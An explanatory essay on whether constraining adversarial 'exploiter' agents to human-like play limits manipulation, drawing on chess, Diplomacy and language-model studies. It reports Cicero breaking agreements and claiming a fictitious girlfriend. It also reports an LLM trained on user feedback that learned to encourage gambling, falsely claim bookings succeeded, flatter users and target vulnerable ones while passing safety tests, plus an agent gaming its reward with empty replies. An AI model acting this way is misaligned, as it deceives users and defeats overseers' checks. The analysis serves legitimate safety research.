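One way to avoid missing weaknesses like KataGo's is to let the exploiter search freely and judge its findings afterwards. A coach who rejects a trap because people never set it can reconsider later, since the trap is still on record. If training penalizes moves that people wouldn't play, the exploiter may never find the trap.

The drawback is that an unpenalized search may find only moves the filter rejects. In the four-move example, the unpenalized exploiter always plays D. If the coach discards every move that people play less than 5 percent of the time, nothing is left, although C would have passed. She could forbid D and train again, and the second exploiter would play C. But if a position has twenty strange traps worth more than C each, she needs twenty-one training runs to reach C. In the four-move example, she would have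 found both C and D with one run at λ = 0.1.

The filter also needs a better criterion than whether people have played this way before, or it will discard the Go attack too. One test is to show the strategy to a few players and see whether they can use it against the learner. This is slow, so it makes sense only for the most damaging findings. For the rest, the coach can check how often the critical position occurs in human games and whether a person would consider the moves leading to it.

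Alternatively, a designer can train the exploiter without a penalty until it finds a strong strategy, then raise λ gradually. As λ rises, the exploiter has to drop unusual moves that don't help it win. An unnecessary rook shuffle before a trap, for example, disappears early, leaving a more human route to the same weakness. The exploiter will stop using some weaknesses altogether, so the designer should save a copy of it at each stage and record the highest λ at which each weakness still appeared.

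However, tightening the constraint doesn't guarantee variety. If the free search settled on D, raising λ will make D less frequent, and C may return only because the human-play model gives it some probability. Starting from several independently trained exploiters would help, but each one adds computation.

SAGE and E² go in the other direction, from mild to aggressive, mainly to help the learner. E² starts at a low intensity to expose basic errors close to normal traffic and raises it as the driver improves. Guo and colleagues also varied the intensity with everything else fixed. Low settings tended to produce sideways collisions late in a run, and high settings produced earlier and more frontal ones. An increasing schedule therefore changes which weaknesses appear as well as how many. Neither paper's ablations include a version without stages, so they don't show how much the schedule contributed.

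SAGE averages two networks to cover a range of settings with less training than a separate network for each setting would need. Nie and colleagues compared the averaged networks with networks trained separately at fixed weights. Against replayed traffic, a network trained with equal weights caused collisions in 58 percent of scenes, while the averaged network at weight 0.5 caused them in 50 percent, with a slightly lower penalty for unnatural maneuvers. The averaged networks cover a similar range to the separately trained ones, and a tester can move between them without further training.

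None of the studies described here measured how many fewer weaknesses a chess exploiter finds when it is penalized for diverging from Maia. The driving results can't be used as an estimate, because chess has no equivalent of driving off the road, and constraints that prevent useless behavior in driving may have less to prevent in chess. The reduction also depends on the learner, as SAGE's results for four drivers show, so a figure for a 1500-rated player might not apply to a stronger one.

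Measuring how many weaknesses the constraints cause exploiters to miss would require training several exploiters at different values of λ, against the same stand-in and with the same amount of computation. A strong player could then sort their wins into distinct weaknesses, and club players could practice what each exploiter found. To measure the benefit, a test could present new positions of the same kind, some with the trap and some without, and compare how often players go wrong before and after practice. Game results would be a much less practical measure. If the position with trap C comes up once in ten games, learning to handle it gains a player about 0.003 points per game, and detecting a change that small would take more than 100,000 games.

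## Whether a human-like opponent can still manipulate

Missing a few weaknesses would be easier to accept if the constraint also kept the exploiter from manipulating the learner. One argument that it does starts from the premise that manipulation is unlike human play. A penalty for diverging from human play would then suppress manipulation too.

The robot that won by lying on the ground fits this argument. No ordinary opponent behaves like that, so a strong enough penalty would have removed the attack. But people also manipulate each other, in chess and elsewhere, and the penalty depends only on how common a move is, not on whether it is manipulative.

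### Definitions of manipulation

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses a definition from earlier research, under which a system manipulates a person if it has an incentive to change their behavior, acts with intent, and acts covertly. A system without a mind can still meet the intent condition if we can understand its behavior as the product of planning about how that behavior affects some objective.

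The exploiter meets all three conditions when it plays the 3...Nd4 trick. Its reward depends on the club player's mistakes, training has favored the move because of how she replies, and she doesn't see why the pawn has been left for her to take. A clubmate who sets the same trap on purpose also meets all three conditions.

Other definitions lead to the same conclusion. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often define manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and contrast it with honest, rational persuasion. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adds that manipulation exploits vulnerabilities in how people make judgments. None of these definitions depends on whether the behavior is rare among people, and all of them cover much of ordinary chess.

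Manipulation also doesn't have to be hidden. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* treats covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation, but says the proxy fails for guilt trips, which can work on someone who knows exactly what is happening. Similarly, a chess player may realize that her opponent is replying instantly to rush her, and hurry anyway.

*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) uses Klenk's criterion that manipulation is influence that aims to be effective but not to reveal reasons to the other person. An exploiter that earns reward only from the learner's losses meets this criterion, even when it steers the club player into the rook ending she always misplays and she learns something true about her chess. For her purposes, distinguishing honest exposure from manufactured mistakes is more useful than any of these definitions.

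### Traps and lies in human records

Traps are common even in grandmaster games, as the first section noted. Chess players call a trick that rescues a lost position a swindle. In the US championship of 1963–64, Larry Evans was losing to Samuel Reshevsky when he prepared a stalemate trick with a quiet pawn move. Reshevsky made a natural capture. Evans then sacrificed his queen and could check the king endlessly with his last rook, because capturing it would have been stalemate. A model that learns from human games learns to set traps and try swindles with the same probability as people do.

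The same is true of lying in Diplomacy. In the full version of the game, players negotiate in private messages before they submit their orders. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed messages from twelve games between people. The players had marked 842 of their 17,289 messages, or about 5 percent, as containing lies. A program that copied these players perfectly would lie in about one of every twenty messages.

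### Two moves the penalty treats alike

Suppose the exploiter has reached a middlegame position that has never occurred in the club player's own games, as is true of most positions after the opening. It has three options:

- Trade queens and head for a rook ending that she also misplays against her clubmates. People choose this 20 percent of the time, and it costs her 0.15 points on average.
- Chase her bishop with the piece that was defending a pawn, so the loose pawn looks like an oversight. She normally checks such pawns before taking them, but here the lure often works. People choose this 20 percent of the time too, and it also costs her 0.15 points on average.
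- Play a quiet move, which people choose 60 percent of the time and which costs her nothing.

The trade is honest exposure and the loose pawn is bait. Under the formula for the best penalized policy, the ratio of their probabilities is

π*(trade) / π*(bait) = [ τ(trade)·exp( v(trade)/λ ) ] / [ τ(bait)·exp( v(bait)/λ ) ] = 1

The exploiter plays the bait and the trade equally often at every penalty weight, each 26 percent of the time at λ = 0.3 and 37 percent at λ = 0.1. A stronger penalty reduces the bait, but it reduces honest exposure equally. If she lost 0.20 points to the bait instead of 0.15, the exploiter would play it 1.65 times as often as the trade at λ = 0.1.

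Reversing the order of the policies in the divergence doesn't separate the two moves, because the solution still depends only on human probability and exploit value. A probability cut-off either keeps or removes both. A soundness floor separates them only if one is objectively worse, and a good bait can be perfectly sound.

To tell them apart, a designer needs to know why the learner goes wrong. Wongkamjan and colleagues developed a way to measure this for proposals in Diplomacy. Player j suggests that player i take action â_i and promises to take action â_j in return. Player i had been planning a_i, and player j may secretly be planning a_j. A function u_i, borrowed from an existing Diplomacy program, estimates how well player i will do after any pair of actions, and u_j does the same for player j. They then calculate three quantities:

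- Bait = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(a_i, â_j), how much player i gains by accepting if player j keeps the promise.
- Switch = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(â_i, a_j), how much worse player i does if player j breaks it.
- Edge = u_j(â_i, a_j) − u_j(a_i, a_j), how much player j gains when player i accepts and is betrayed.

In chess, edge roughly corresponds to exploit value, which is the same for the trade and the loose pawn. The bait term would be large only for the pawn, because the pawn would be free if the opponent had forgotten to defend it. Leaving her rook passive in the ending offers no such gain. But chess players don't make promises, so the designer would have to estimate which reply the learner expects.

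Wongkamjan and colleagues fed the three values and the text of each message to a small classifier and tested it on 1,000 messages containing 80 lies. Its precision was 0.95, so nearly all the messages it flagged were lies. A general language model given similar messages flagged almost half as deceptive. Precision doesn't measure how many lies the classifier missed, but the result suggests that estimated values carry information about deception that the wording alone does not.

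### When human norms help

The best reply to these objections is that people have norms against some kinds of manipulation, which makes those kinds rare in the data, so the penalty suppresses them. In the twelve Diplomacy games, 286 messages, or 1.7 percent, were lies about moves. If an exploiter lied this way at every opportunity, and the reference policy gave each lie a probability of 1.7 percent, each lie would add 4.1 nats of divergence. At λ = 0.3, the penalty for each lie would be 1.2 points, which is more than a win is worth.

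A penalty for departing from human play limits manipulation only if the reference policy distinguishes manipulation from honest play. In one Diplomacy game, Russia told Turkey that it would move its army from Ukraine to Galicia and asked for support. Russia had marked the message as a lie, but an honest player could have written the same words, so a model of human messages gives them the same probability in both cases. The designer can detect the lie only by comparing the message with Russia's orders, so the penalty has to cover messages and orders together.

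The average rate of lying can also be misleading, because people lie more when they gain from it. Suppose players lie in 30 percent of messages on the turn before a betrayal. A lie on that turn then adds only 1.2 nats, and an exploiter will look for such turns.

Evidence is mixed on whether Cicero, Meta's program that plays Diplomacy and negotiates in English, can manipulate people. Cicero plans its moves with a search that stays close to a model of human play, like the Diplomacy programs described earlier. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran two dozen games between Cicero and people. They compared each player's messages with the orders that followed, and asked people to mark lies. Cicero won nearly every game but was less deceptive and less persuasive than its human opponents.

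However, Cicero may have been honest because it had little use for deception, rather than because it stayed close to human play. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, the best form of communication gained a player 0.2 supply centers, with a margin of error that included zero. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Cicero also writes its messages from the moves it currently plans, so many of its promises are true when it sends them.

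A program that deceives less than people do can still deceive when it matters, and Cicero was not always honest. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, describes one game in which Cicero made a commitment it never intended to keep, and another in which it broke a non-aggression agreement with a human player. Cicero also referred to a girlfriend it didn't have, which may have helped it pass as a person.

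In chess, keeping an agent close to human play does more to limit distracting chat messages than traps on the board, because many players would consider such messages bad manners but hardly anyone objects to a trap. Even an agent that imitated people perfectly would still manipulate as much as people do. That may not be enough if, as Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception and manipulation than we ordinarily apply to people.

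### Teaching a bad habit over several games

An exploiter can also manufacture a mistake by letting a bad habit succeed for a while and then punishing it.

Suppose the club player has Black and the exploiter leaves its pawn on b2 undefended. In some positions her queen can take the pawn and escape, but the exploiter gains enough time to compensate, so neither side comes out ahead. In other, similar-looking positions the pawn is poisoned, because a knight move traps the queen after she takes it. People leave the safe pawn undefended in 80 percent of games and the poisoned one in 20 percent. If she takes the poisoned pawn, she loses 0.50 points.

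Against a new opponent she checks carefully and takes the poisoned pawn only 10 percent of the time. After one safe pawn from the same opponent she checks less, and the rate rises to 15 percent, then to 25, 40 and 60 percent after two, three and four safe pawns in a row. A poisoned pawn makes her careful again. The table shows what several plans achieve over five games, calculated from these invented numbers.

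| Exploiter's plan | Her expected loss | Divergence from human play, nats |
|---|---|---|
| Mix safe and poisoned pawns as people do | 0.11 | 0 |
| Poisoned pawn first, then four safe ones | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| Four safe pawns, then a poisoned one | 0.30 | 2.5 |
| Poisoned pawn every time | 0.25 | 8.0 |

An opponent does the most damage by offering a safe pawn in each of four games and a poisoned one in the fifth, nearly three times as much as an ordinary opponent does. Every move is common in human play, and the share of poisoned pawns is exactly the human 20 percent. Most of the player's risk of error in the fifth game comes from the first four, since she would take the poisoned pawn only a sixth as often against a new opponent.

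The KL penalty counts against this plan, but only as much as against the harmless plan that starts with the poisoned pawn. It also increases the advantage of teaching the habit over poisoning the pawn every time, from 0.05 points without a penalty to 0.60 at λ = 0.1, because the exploiter can set few traps and gains most by getting as much as possible from each one. If training covers all five games together, the best exploiter at λ = 0.1 follows the habit-teaching plan in a third of its five-game series, compared with 8 percent for people.

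A 5 percent cut-off allows both kinds of pawn, and so does a soundness floor if the poisoned version is a good move in its own right. An observer learns nothing from counting poisoned pawns but can learn something from their order. An exploiter that always follows the plan is 12 times as likely as a person to produce that order, so seeing it in two series is evidence of about 150 to 1 for an exploiter over a person.

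Erasing the exploiter's memory after each game and rewarding it for one game at a time stops the plan completely. Many chess exploiters would meet this condition by accident. If the stand-in for the club player is a fixed model such as Maia, losing one game doesn't change how it plays the next, so the exploiter can't teach it habits. The danger arises when a designer uses a stand-in that learns from game to game, as Dezfouli and colleagues did in their choice task, or keeps training the exploiter on games with a real person.

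Game theorists have studied this situation as a contest between an optimizer, who plans ahead, and a learner, who follows a fixed rule for learning from past rounds. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) explains that the optimizer can set up rounds in which the learner responds badly, because common learning rules rely on earlier rounds.

Some ways of learning limit the damage. A player's regret is the difference between what she earned and what she would have earned by always choosing the best single action. Her swap regret is the most she could have gained by replacing every use of one action with another, such as declining in all the games where she took the pawn. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) proves that if her swap regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the optimizer's total is at most

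V·T + o(T)

V is the Stackelberg value, the most the optimizer could get per round by committing in advance to a strategy against an opponent who responds optimally, and o(T) grows more slowly than T. When the learner has only two actions, ordinary regret is enough for the result.

In the pawn example, V is zero, because she can always decline and lose nothing. If she learned this well, her average loss per game would shrink toward zero over a long series. But the theorem gives no guarantee for five games, and it applies to a learning rule, which a tired person may not follow. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) adds that regret doesn't account for how an adaptive opponent would have reacted if the learner had played differently. Its main result is that finding the optimizer's best strategy can be computationally intractable, but this gives the learner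 little protection, since a simple plan like the one above is enough to do harm.

### Language models trained on user feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) provide evidence from another domain that manipulation can become subtler when designers add safeguards. They trained a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn approval from simulated users. The model resembled an exploiter in that taking advantage of the user was sometimes the easiest way to earn reward, but its reward came from users' ratings rather than their mistakes.

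In each round, the model talked with users whom another language model simulated and who rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the model on both groups, and repeated the process. They used four kinds of conversation:

- With users who wanted support for a harmful habit, such as gambling, the model learned to encourage the habit.
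- With users who wanted to book a ticket, the booking tool always failed. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
- With users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- With users who asked political questions, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view they seemed to hold.

These behaviors appeared within a few rounds, although the model was almost entirely well behaved at first. The training method, KTO, includes a setting that limits how far the model moves from a reference model, but this didn't prevent the behaviors. The reference was another language model rather than a record of how decent advisers behave, so this is only a weak test of a human-likeness penalty.

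In the conversations about harmful habits, Williams and colleagues also varied how many users would reward bad advice. When only 2 percent would, the model learned to give it to them and behave properly with everyone else, so an average over all users would hardly show the problem. The model identified these users from a short description of their character. In another version, the only clue was the user's favorite color, and the model learned to use that even faster. When the descriptions contained no clue, the model used the conversation itself, and gave harmful replies to 75 percent of the vulnerable users and, by mistake, to 20 percent of the others.

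The researchers then tried two safeguards. One was to mix standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75 percent of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was. Those tests had already missed most of the problem. When 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the model scored the same as it had before training.

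The other safeguard, a second language model that removed harmful conversations from the training data, often helped. In the booking task, this filter stopped the model from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A friend might ask the same question, and the filter let it through. Similarly, a chess designer who bans unsound traps could end up with an exploiter that specializes in sound ones.

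Williams and colleagues used no real users, and they acknowledge that some of their set-ups were artificial. Models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed similar behavior, so the result doesn't depend on one small model. Longer conversations of up to ten turns made training unstable and didn't noticeably increase the harm. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about long plans like the poisoned pawn.

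More recent tests measure manipulation directly. *CogManip* (2026) scores newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6, on 15 manipulative strategies over conversations of several turns. The strategies include some that are familiar from human arguments, such as claiming false authority, denying what the user remembers, and doubling down after the user points out an error. The rule for doubling down considers the model's private reasoning as well as its reply, presumably because someone who sincerely disagrees might write the same reply.

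Private reasoning can mislead too. When Williams and colleagues let their trained model reason before replying, the reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a judge who looks for an admitted plan to manipulate will miss most of these cases.

### Checking whether the error recurs

A designer can test for manufactured mistakes by comparing how often the learner makes an error against the exploiter with how often she makes it against ordinary opponents. In the poisoned-pawn example the rates are 60 and 10 percent, so the exploiter manufactured five-sixths of the errors made against it. Most real cases will probably also mix manufactured and ordinary errors, so a percentage describes them better than a yes or no.

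The designer can also build the comparison into training by giving the exploiter credit only for the loss that the error would cause at the rate it occurs in ordinary games. Suppose the trade into the rook ending keeps its full value of 0.15, but the loose pawn works only a tenth as often in ordinary games, so its value drops to 0.015. At λ = 0.1, the exploiter chooses the trade 52 percent of the time and the loose pawn 13 percent of the time, which is less often than people choose the loose pawn. Adjusting the KL penalty alone cannot separate the two moves in this way.

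The main weakness is lack of data. If poisoned pawns appear in one ordinary game out of thirty, the club player needs 600 games to meet twenty of them. If she takes two of them, her true rate could still be anywhere from about 1 to 32 percent. A designer can instead run thousands of games between the stand-in and the human-play model, but errors in either one will then affect the results.

An exploiter's score could also change a lot depending on what counts as the same error. If only the same move in the same position counts, almost no errors recur, because middlegame positions hardly ever repeat. Defining the error as taking a pawn without checking that it is safe would group the loose pawn with many unrelated blunders. A coach might choose a definition in between, such as taking a pawn with the queen when a knight can then trap the queen.

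The exploiter may teach the club player a habit that spreads to her ordinary games, and the test would then classify it as a weakness she already had. The comparison should therefore use games she played before she met the exploiter. Even then, the test will reject any attack that ordinary opponents haven't discovered yet, including the one that beat KataGo.

### Rewarding later improvement

Alternatively, the designer can avoid having to classify the learner's errors by rewarding the exploiter for how much she then improves against opponents the exploiter has never played. An exploiter that repeatedly tricks her in ways nobody else would gets no reward, because learning to avoid those tricks doesn't help her win ordinary games. One that shows her the rook ending is rewarded once she has learned to defend it.

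Measuring this benefit from game results is slow. Detecting even an improvement of 0.05 points per game takes roughly 650 games before the training and 650 after, and by then she may have improved for other reasons. The exploiter also has to work out which of hundreds of games caused the improvement. This is practical with a machine learner, since engineers can copy it, train each copy on a different set of findings, and test the copies in thousands of games. A fixed model like Maia can't replace a person here, because it doesn't learn from its losses.

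The exploiter can also game this reward. If the designer measures the learner's starting level after a few games with the exploiter, the exploiter can teach her a bad habit in those games, cure it later, and receive credit for the recovery. The designer therefore has to measure her starting level before the first game. If the designer replaces the slow measurement with the learner's own rating of each lesson, this creates the situation that Williams and colleagues studied, and the exploiter may learn to please her instead of improving her chess.

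Even a reward that accurately measures the club player's improvement changes what the exploiter is trained to do. If drilling one common opening is the fastest way to help the player, the exploiter will do that and stop looking for unusual weaknesses.

The table compares how the constraints affect five kinds of manipulation. "Reduces" means that the exploiter uses that kind of manipulation less often than it would without the constraint, though perhaps still more often than people do.

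| Constraint | Moves no person plays | Rare trap | Common bait | Habit taught over several games | Pressure by clock or chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on moves | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces, but honest exposure equally | Reduces, but no more than harmless orders | Misses |
| Detectability penalty | Reduces if the observer recognizes them | Reduces if it repeats | Misses unless very frequent | Misses unless the observer records the order | Reduces if the observer sees it |
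| Probability cut-off | Stops | Stops below the threshold | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Soundness floor | Stops only unsound moves | Stops only unsound traps | Stops only unsound bait | Misses if each move is sound | Misses |
| No memory between games | Misses | Misses | Misses | Stops | Misses |
| Fixed delay, no chat | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Stops |
| Credit only for recurring errors | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces if the comparison uses earlier games | Reduces |
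| Reward for later improvement | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces if the first measurement precedes any contact | Reduces |

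## What closeness to human play guarantees

A constraint that doesn't prevent manipulation may still limit how often it happens. If people set a certain kind of trap in 1 percent of their games, an exploiter that stays close to human play might set it in 2 percent of its games, or in 80 percent. A designer can calculate the limit without deciding what counts as manipulation. The limit applies to any event that someone could recognize from a full record of the game, including the learner's replies, as long as the learner would reply the same way to an ordinary opponent who played the same moves.

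### Capping the ratio

Suppose no move is more than k times as likely from the exploiter as from people. An event such as "the opponent sets a trap" covers one or more moves, and each of them has at most k times its human probability. The event therefore can't be more than k times as common either. With m for the human rate:

exploiter's rate ≤ k · m

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent with this property. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) motivates the proposal with the example of an agent whose only task is to make money on the stock market, so it has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

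A quantilizer ranks actions by value and keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of human play. It then chooses among them in the same proportions as people do, so no action is more than 1/q times as likely as under human play. In the four-move example with q = 1/2, it keeps D, C and B, which make up 40 percent of human play, and a sixth of A's 60 percent. It therefore plays D 2 percent of the time, C 18 percent, B 60 percent and A 20 percent. Its trap rate is 20 percent, exactly twice the human rate.

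The quantilizer's exploit value is 0.096 points, close to the 0.106 of the penalized exploiter at λ = 0.3, which sets traps 25 percent of the time and plays D nearly six times as often as people do. The quantilizer sets fewer traps but would be easier to detect, because it diverges from human play by 0.33 nats, three times as much as the penalized exploiter. Most of that divergence comes from playing the ordinary move B twice as often as people do and A much less.

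A cap is relative to what people do. If people set traps in 30 percent of games, a cap of 2 allows 60 percent.

### What a KL limit allows

A limit on KL divergence also restricts how often an event can occur, but less tightly. If we sort games only by whether the event happened, the divergence can't increase, because sorting discards information. With p for the exploiter's rate, this gives:

p · ln(p/m) + (1 − p) · ln( (1 − p)/(1 − m) ) ≤ KL(exploiter‖human)

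The left side is the binary KL divergence. In the four-move example at λ = 0.3, people set traps 10 percent of the time and the total divergence is 0.113 nats, so the exploiter's rate can't exceed about 27 percent. Its actual rate is 25 percent, slightly below the limit because some of the divergence comes from raising D relative to C and B relative to A, which doesn't affect the combined trap rate. For trap D alone, the limit is 8.6 percent and the actual rate is 5.8 percent.

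The L1 distance that Casper planned to use in place of KL divergence would be worse for this purpose. Suppose a designer lets the exploiter move 10 percentage points of probability from some moves to others. The exploiter gains most by taking all ten from A and giving them to D, whose rate rises from 1 to 11 percent. If people never played D, the exploiter could still play it 10 percent of the time, whereas a finite limit on KL divergence would at least rule it out. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that under an L1 limit, only the actions that maximize the reward become more likely.

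### From one move to a whole game

The divergence over a game is the expected sum of the divergences at each move. Thirty decisions like the one in the example add up to 3.4 nats, which makes the limit very loose. An event that occurs in 1 percent of human games could occur in up to about 83 percent of the exploiter's games, and one that occurs in one in a million human games could occur in up to 29 percent.

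These are upper limits, and the exploiter may stay well below them. For example, an opponent who sets at least eight traps in the thirty decisions might leave the club player too short of time to check anything. If the decisions are independent, a person sets that many in 0.8 percent of games and the exploiter does so in 49 percent, below the limit of about 80 percent. The exploiter is two and a half times as likely as a person to set a trap at each decision, which makes it about sixty times as likely to set at least eight in a game.

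The penalty weight λ also limits how far the exploiter can diverge from human play. The exploiter can always copy human play and receive no penalty, so the best penalized policy never incurs a penalty larger than the exploit value it gains. A game is worth at most 1 point, so at λ = 0.3 the total divergence can't exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3 nats. Thirty decisions as damaging as the example would total about 3.2 points, roughly three times what a game is worth, so they could all occur in one game only if the stakes were smaller and λ were proportionally smaller. Even at λ = 0.3, a divergence of 3.3 nats would let an event that occurs in 1 percent of human games occur in up to 82 percent of the exploiter's games.

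Ratio caps on single moves have the same weakness. With a cap of 2 at each of thirty decisions, some sequences of moves can be 2³⁰ (about a billion) times as likely as in human play. The quantilizer described above would set eight or more traps in 24 percent of games, about thirty times as often as people do.

The designer can avoid this by applying the cap to whole games. The program could play a thousand games between the human-play model and the stand-in for the club player, then keep the 500 in which the stand-in did worst. In this sample, no event is more than twice as common as in the full thousand games, however many moves it takes.

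Rare exploits become hard to discover. A trap that people set in one game out of a thousand appears in at most two of the exploiter's games out of a thousand, and a long, odd plan like the attack on KataGo would practically never appear. A KL budget for the whole game also weakens the exploiter. If it has to spread 0.113 nats over thirty decisions instead of using that much on each, its gain over ordinary play falls by about 84 percent. But the smaller budget also gives a tighter guarantee: an event that occurs in 1 percent of human games can occur in less than 9 percent of the exploiter's games, down from a limit of 83 percent.

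Even a whole-game budget doesn't cover habits that the exploiter teaches over several games. People offer four safe pawns and then a poisoned one in 8 percent of five-game series. A cap of 2 on the whole series would limit the exploiter to doing so in at most 16 percent. The budget therefore has to cover all of the club player's interaction with that exploiter.

### When the model is unsure about people

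All these limits restrict how far the exploiter can be from the human-play model, but the club player cares how far it is from people. Closeness to the model doesn't guarantee closeness to people. If the model gives even a small probability to a rook shuffle that people never play, an exploiter that copies the model has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from people.

Cohen and colleagues show that for an ideally open-minded imitator, the problem goes beyond a few bad estimates. Their imitator considers every computer program that might describe how a person behaves. It starts by halving a program's weight for each additional bit of length, and updates the weights as it observes the person. This procedure, called Solomonoff induction, is impossible to run, but it's a standard model of ideal prediction.

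Suppose we take any program that describes the person well and add the instruction "once some new event happens, do whatever earns the most reward." Until that event happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of past data can favor one over the other, and the altered program keeps its weight relative to the original. If the extra instruction takes 20 bits, which is an invented and probably optimistic figure, the altered program has about one millionth of the original's weight.

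An exploiter can wait for the event and then behave like the altered program. This adds at most ln 1,000,000, or about 14 nats, to its divergence, no matter how long it continues, because the imitator soon assigns high probability to the new behavior. The earlier calculation for the Go attack gave the same figure when one player in a million always used the attack, but here no such player has to exist.

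More data barely helps. As records grow, the simplest event that hasn't happened yet becomes more complex to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity increases more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem shows that a near-optimal policy with a small divergence exists, but not that training will find it. Maia also isn't a Solomonoff inductor. To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language-model agent to play a teacher in a conversation with a student. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies were, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Mixtral, an open language model trained to predict text, served as both the student and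 the reference policy. The agent's network was built so that its total divergence could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

With 20 nats of divergence allowed, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. After those, Mixtral assigned a higher probability to more silence, so the agent could continue with almost no penalty. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more empty replies. With 10 nats, the agent was less consistently silent. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's conversations better in 89 percent of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 85 percent of those with the 10-nat agent.

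If an agent always does something that people do once in 22,000 conversations, it diverges from them by about 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations Mixtral was trained on has a teacher who keeps giving empty replies. The 10-nat agent therefore probably diverged from people by more than its budget. Making conversations longer with the same total budget lowered the divergence per word but did not make empty replies rarer, and with 20 nats they became more frequent.

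The experiment had only a few training runs, and the researchers discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because the agent had learned too little. It also didn't test the part of the theory about reward-seeking after a new event. But it shows that a simple, repetitive behavior can need much less divergence than its rarity among people would suggest.

Chess models that take recent moves as input might have the same weakness. After an exploiter has shuffled its rook back and forth three times, a model such as Maia-3 might assign a higher probability to a fourth shuffle, which would shrink the penalty. Maia-2 takes only the current position as input, so repeating the shuffle would not reduce its penalty. Move history makes predictions more accurate in ordinary games, but it may also make them easier for an exploiter to manipulate.

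Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator as the reference policy. It keeps every description of the person that remains reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true description is among them, which the method makes very likely, no action gets a higher probability than people give it. An agent that stays within a budget measured against this imitator then also stays within that budget when measured against people.

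Nobody can run the exact version of this method either, and Cohen and colleagues have not tested it in experiments. Someone designing a chess agent could approximate it by training several models of human play and using the lowest probability that any of them assigns to each move. If one model overstated the probability of the rook shuffle, a more accurate one would still keep the penalty high. But all the models might overstate it. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse such approximations where the outcome could be catastrophic.

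The pessimistic imitator also increases the discovery cost. Because it uses the models' lowest estimate for each move, its probabilities add up to less than 1 whenever the models disagree. If they add up to 0.9, even the most human-like exploiter has a divergence of ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats per move, and thirty such moves use up more than 3 nats. In the original proposal, the agent can ask a person for help instead of acting, and it needs help less often over time. A chess program could ask a coach to choose its move, but a coach won't do that for thousands of training games.

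### Limiting the positions reached

Small changes in behavior can lead to very different situations. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give the example of a program that controls a diabetic patient's insulin. Its reward puts too much weight on the price of insulin, so the program gives slightly less at each step than a reference policy would. Each dose looks normal, but the patient's blood glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

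Laidlaw and colleagues address the compounding problem by penalizing differences in how often the two policies visit each combination of state and action, rather than comparing actions alone. In chess, a state would be a position, so an exploiter couldn't escape the penalty by reaching strange positions through many ordinary-looking moves.

They also replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence (χ²), which is the exploiter's average value of π/τ, minus 1. KL averages the logarithm of that ratio, so it increases much more slowly when the exploiter does something humans very rarely do. The next table applies three limits to the same comparison of exploiter and human behavior. A ratio cap of 2 guarantees a χ² of at most 1, which in turn guarantees a KL divergence of at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

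| Human rate of the event | Ratio cap of 2 | χ² of 1 | KL of 0.69 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 40% | 58% |
| 1% | 2% | 11% | 28% |
| One in a million | Two in a million | 0.1% | 6.8% |

Laidlaw and colleagues use χ² to prove a guarantee about rewards. They assume that the designer optimizes a proxy, meaning an imperfect measure of the real goal, and that the two have a correlation of r in the situations that the reference policy visits. If we measure each gain over the reference policy in standard deviations, then:

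real gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

We can apply the formula to the last section's exploiter, which chose between trading into a rook ending, leaving a loose pawn as bait, and playing a quiet move. The proxy counts the trade and the bait as 0.15 points each. Suppose the real goal counts the bait as only 0.015, because the bait works a tenth as often in ordinary games. Under human play, the correlation between the proxy and the real goal is 0.69. At λ = 0.1, the formula guarantees that the exploiter beats human play on the real goal by at least 0.017 points. The actual margin is 0.029.

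But the exploiter also uses the bait 37 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for people. The guarantee applies to the average of the real goal as the designer defines it, so an increase in useful lessons can outweigh an increase in manipulation. A designer who finds manipulation unacceptable would have to penalize it in the real goal, which would lower the correlation and might leave no guarantee.

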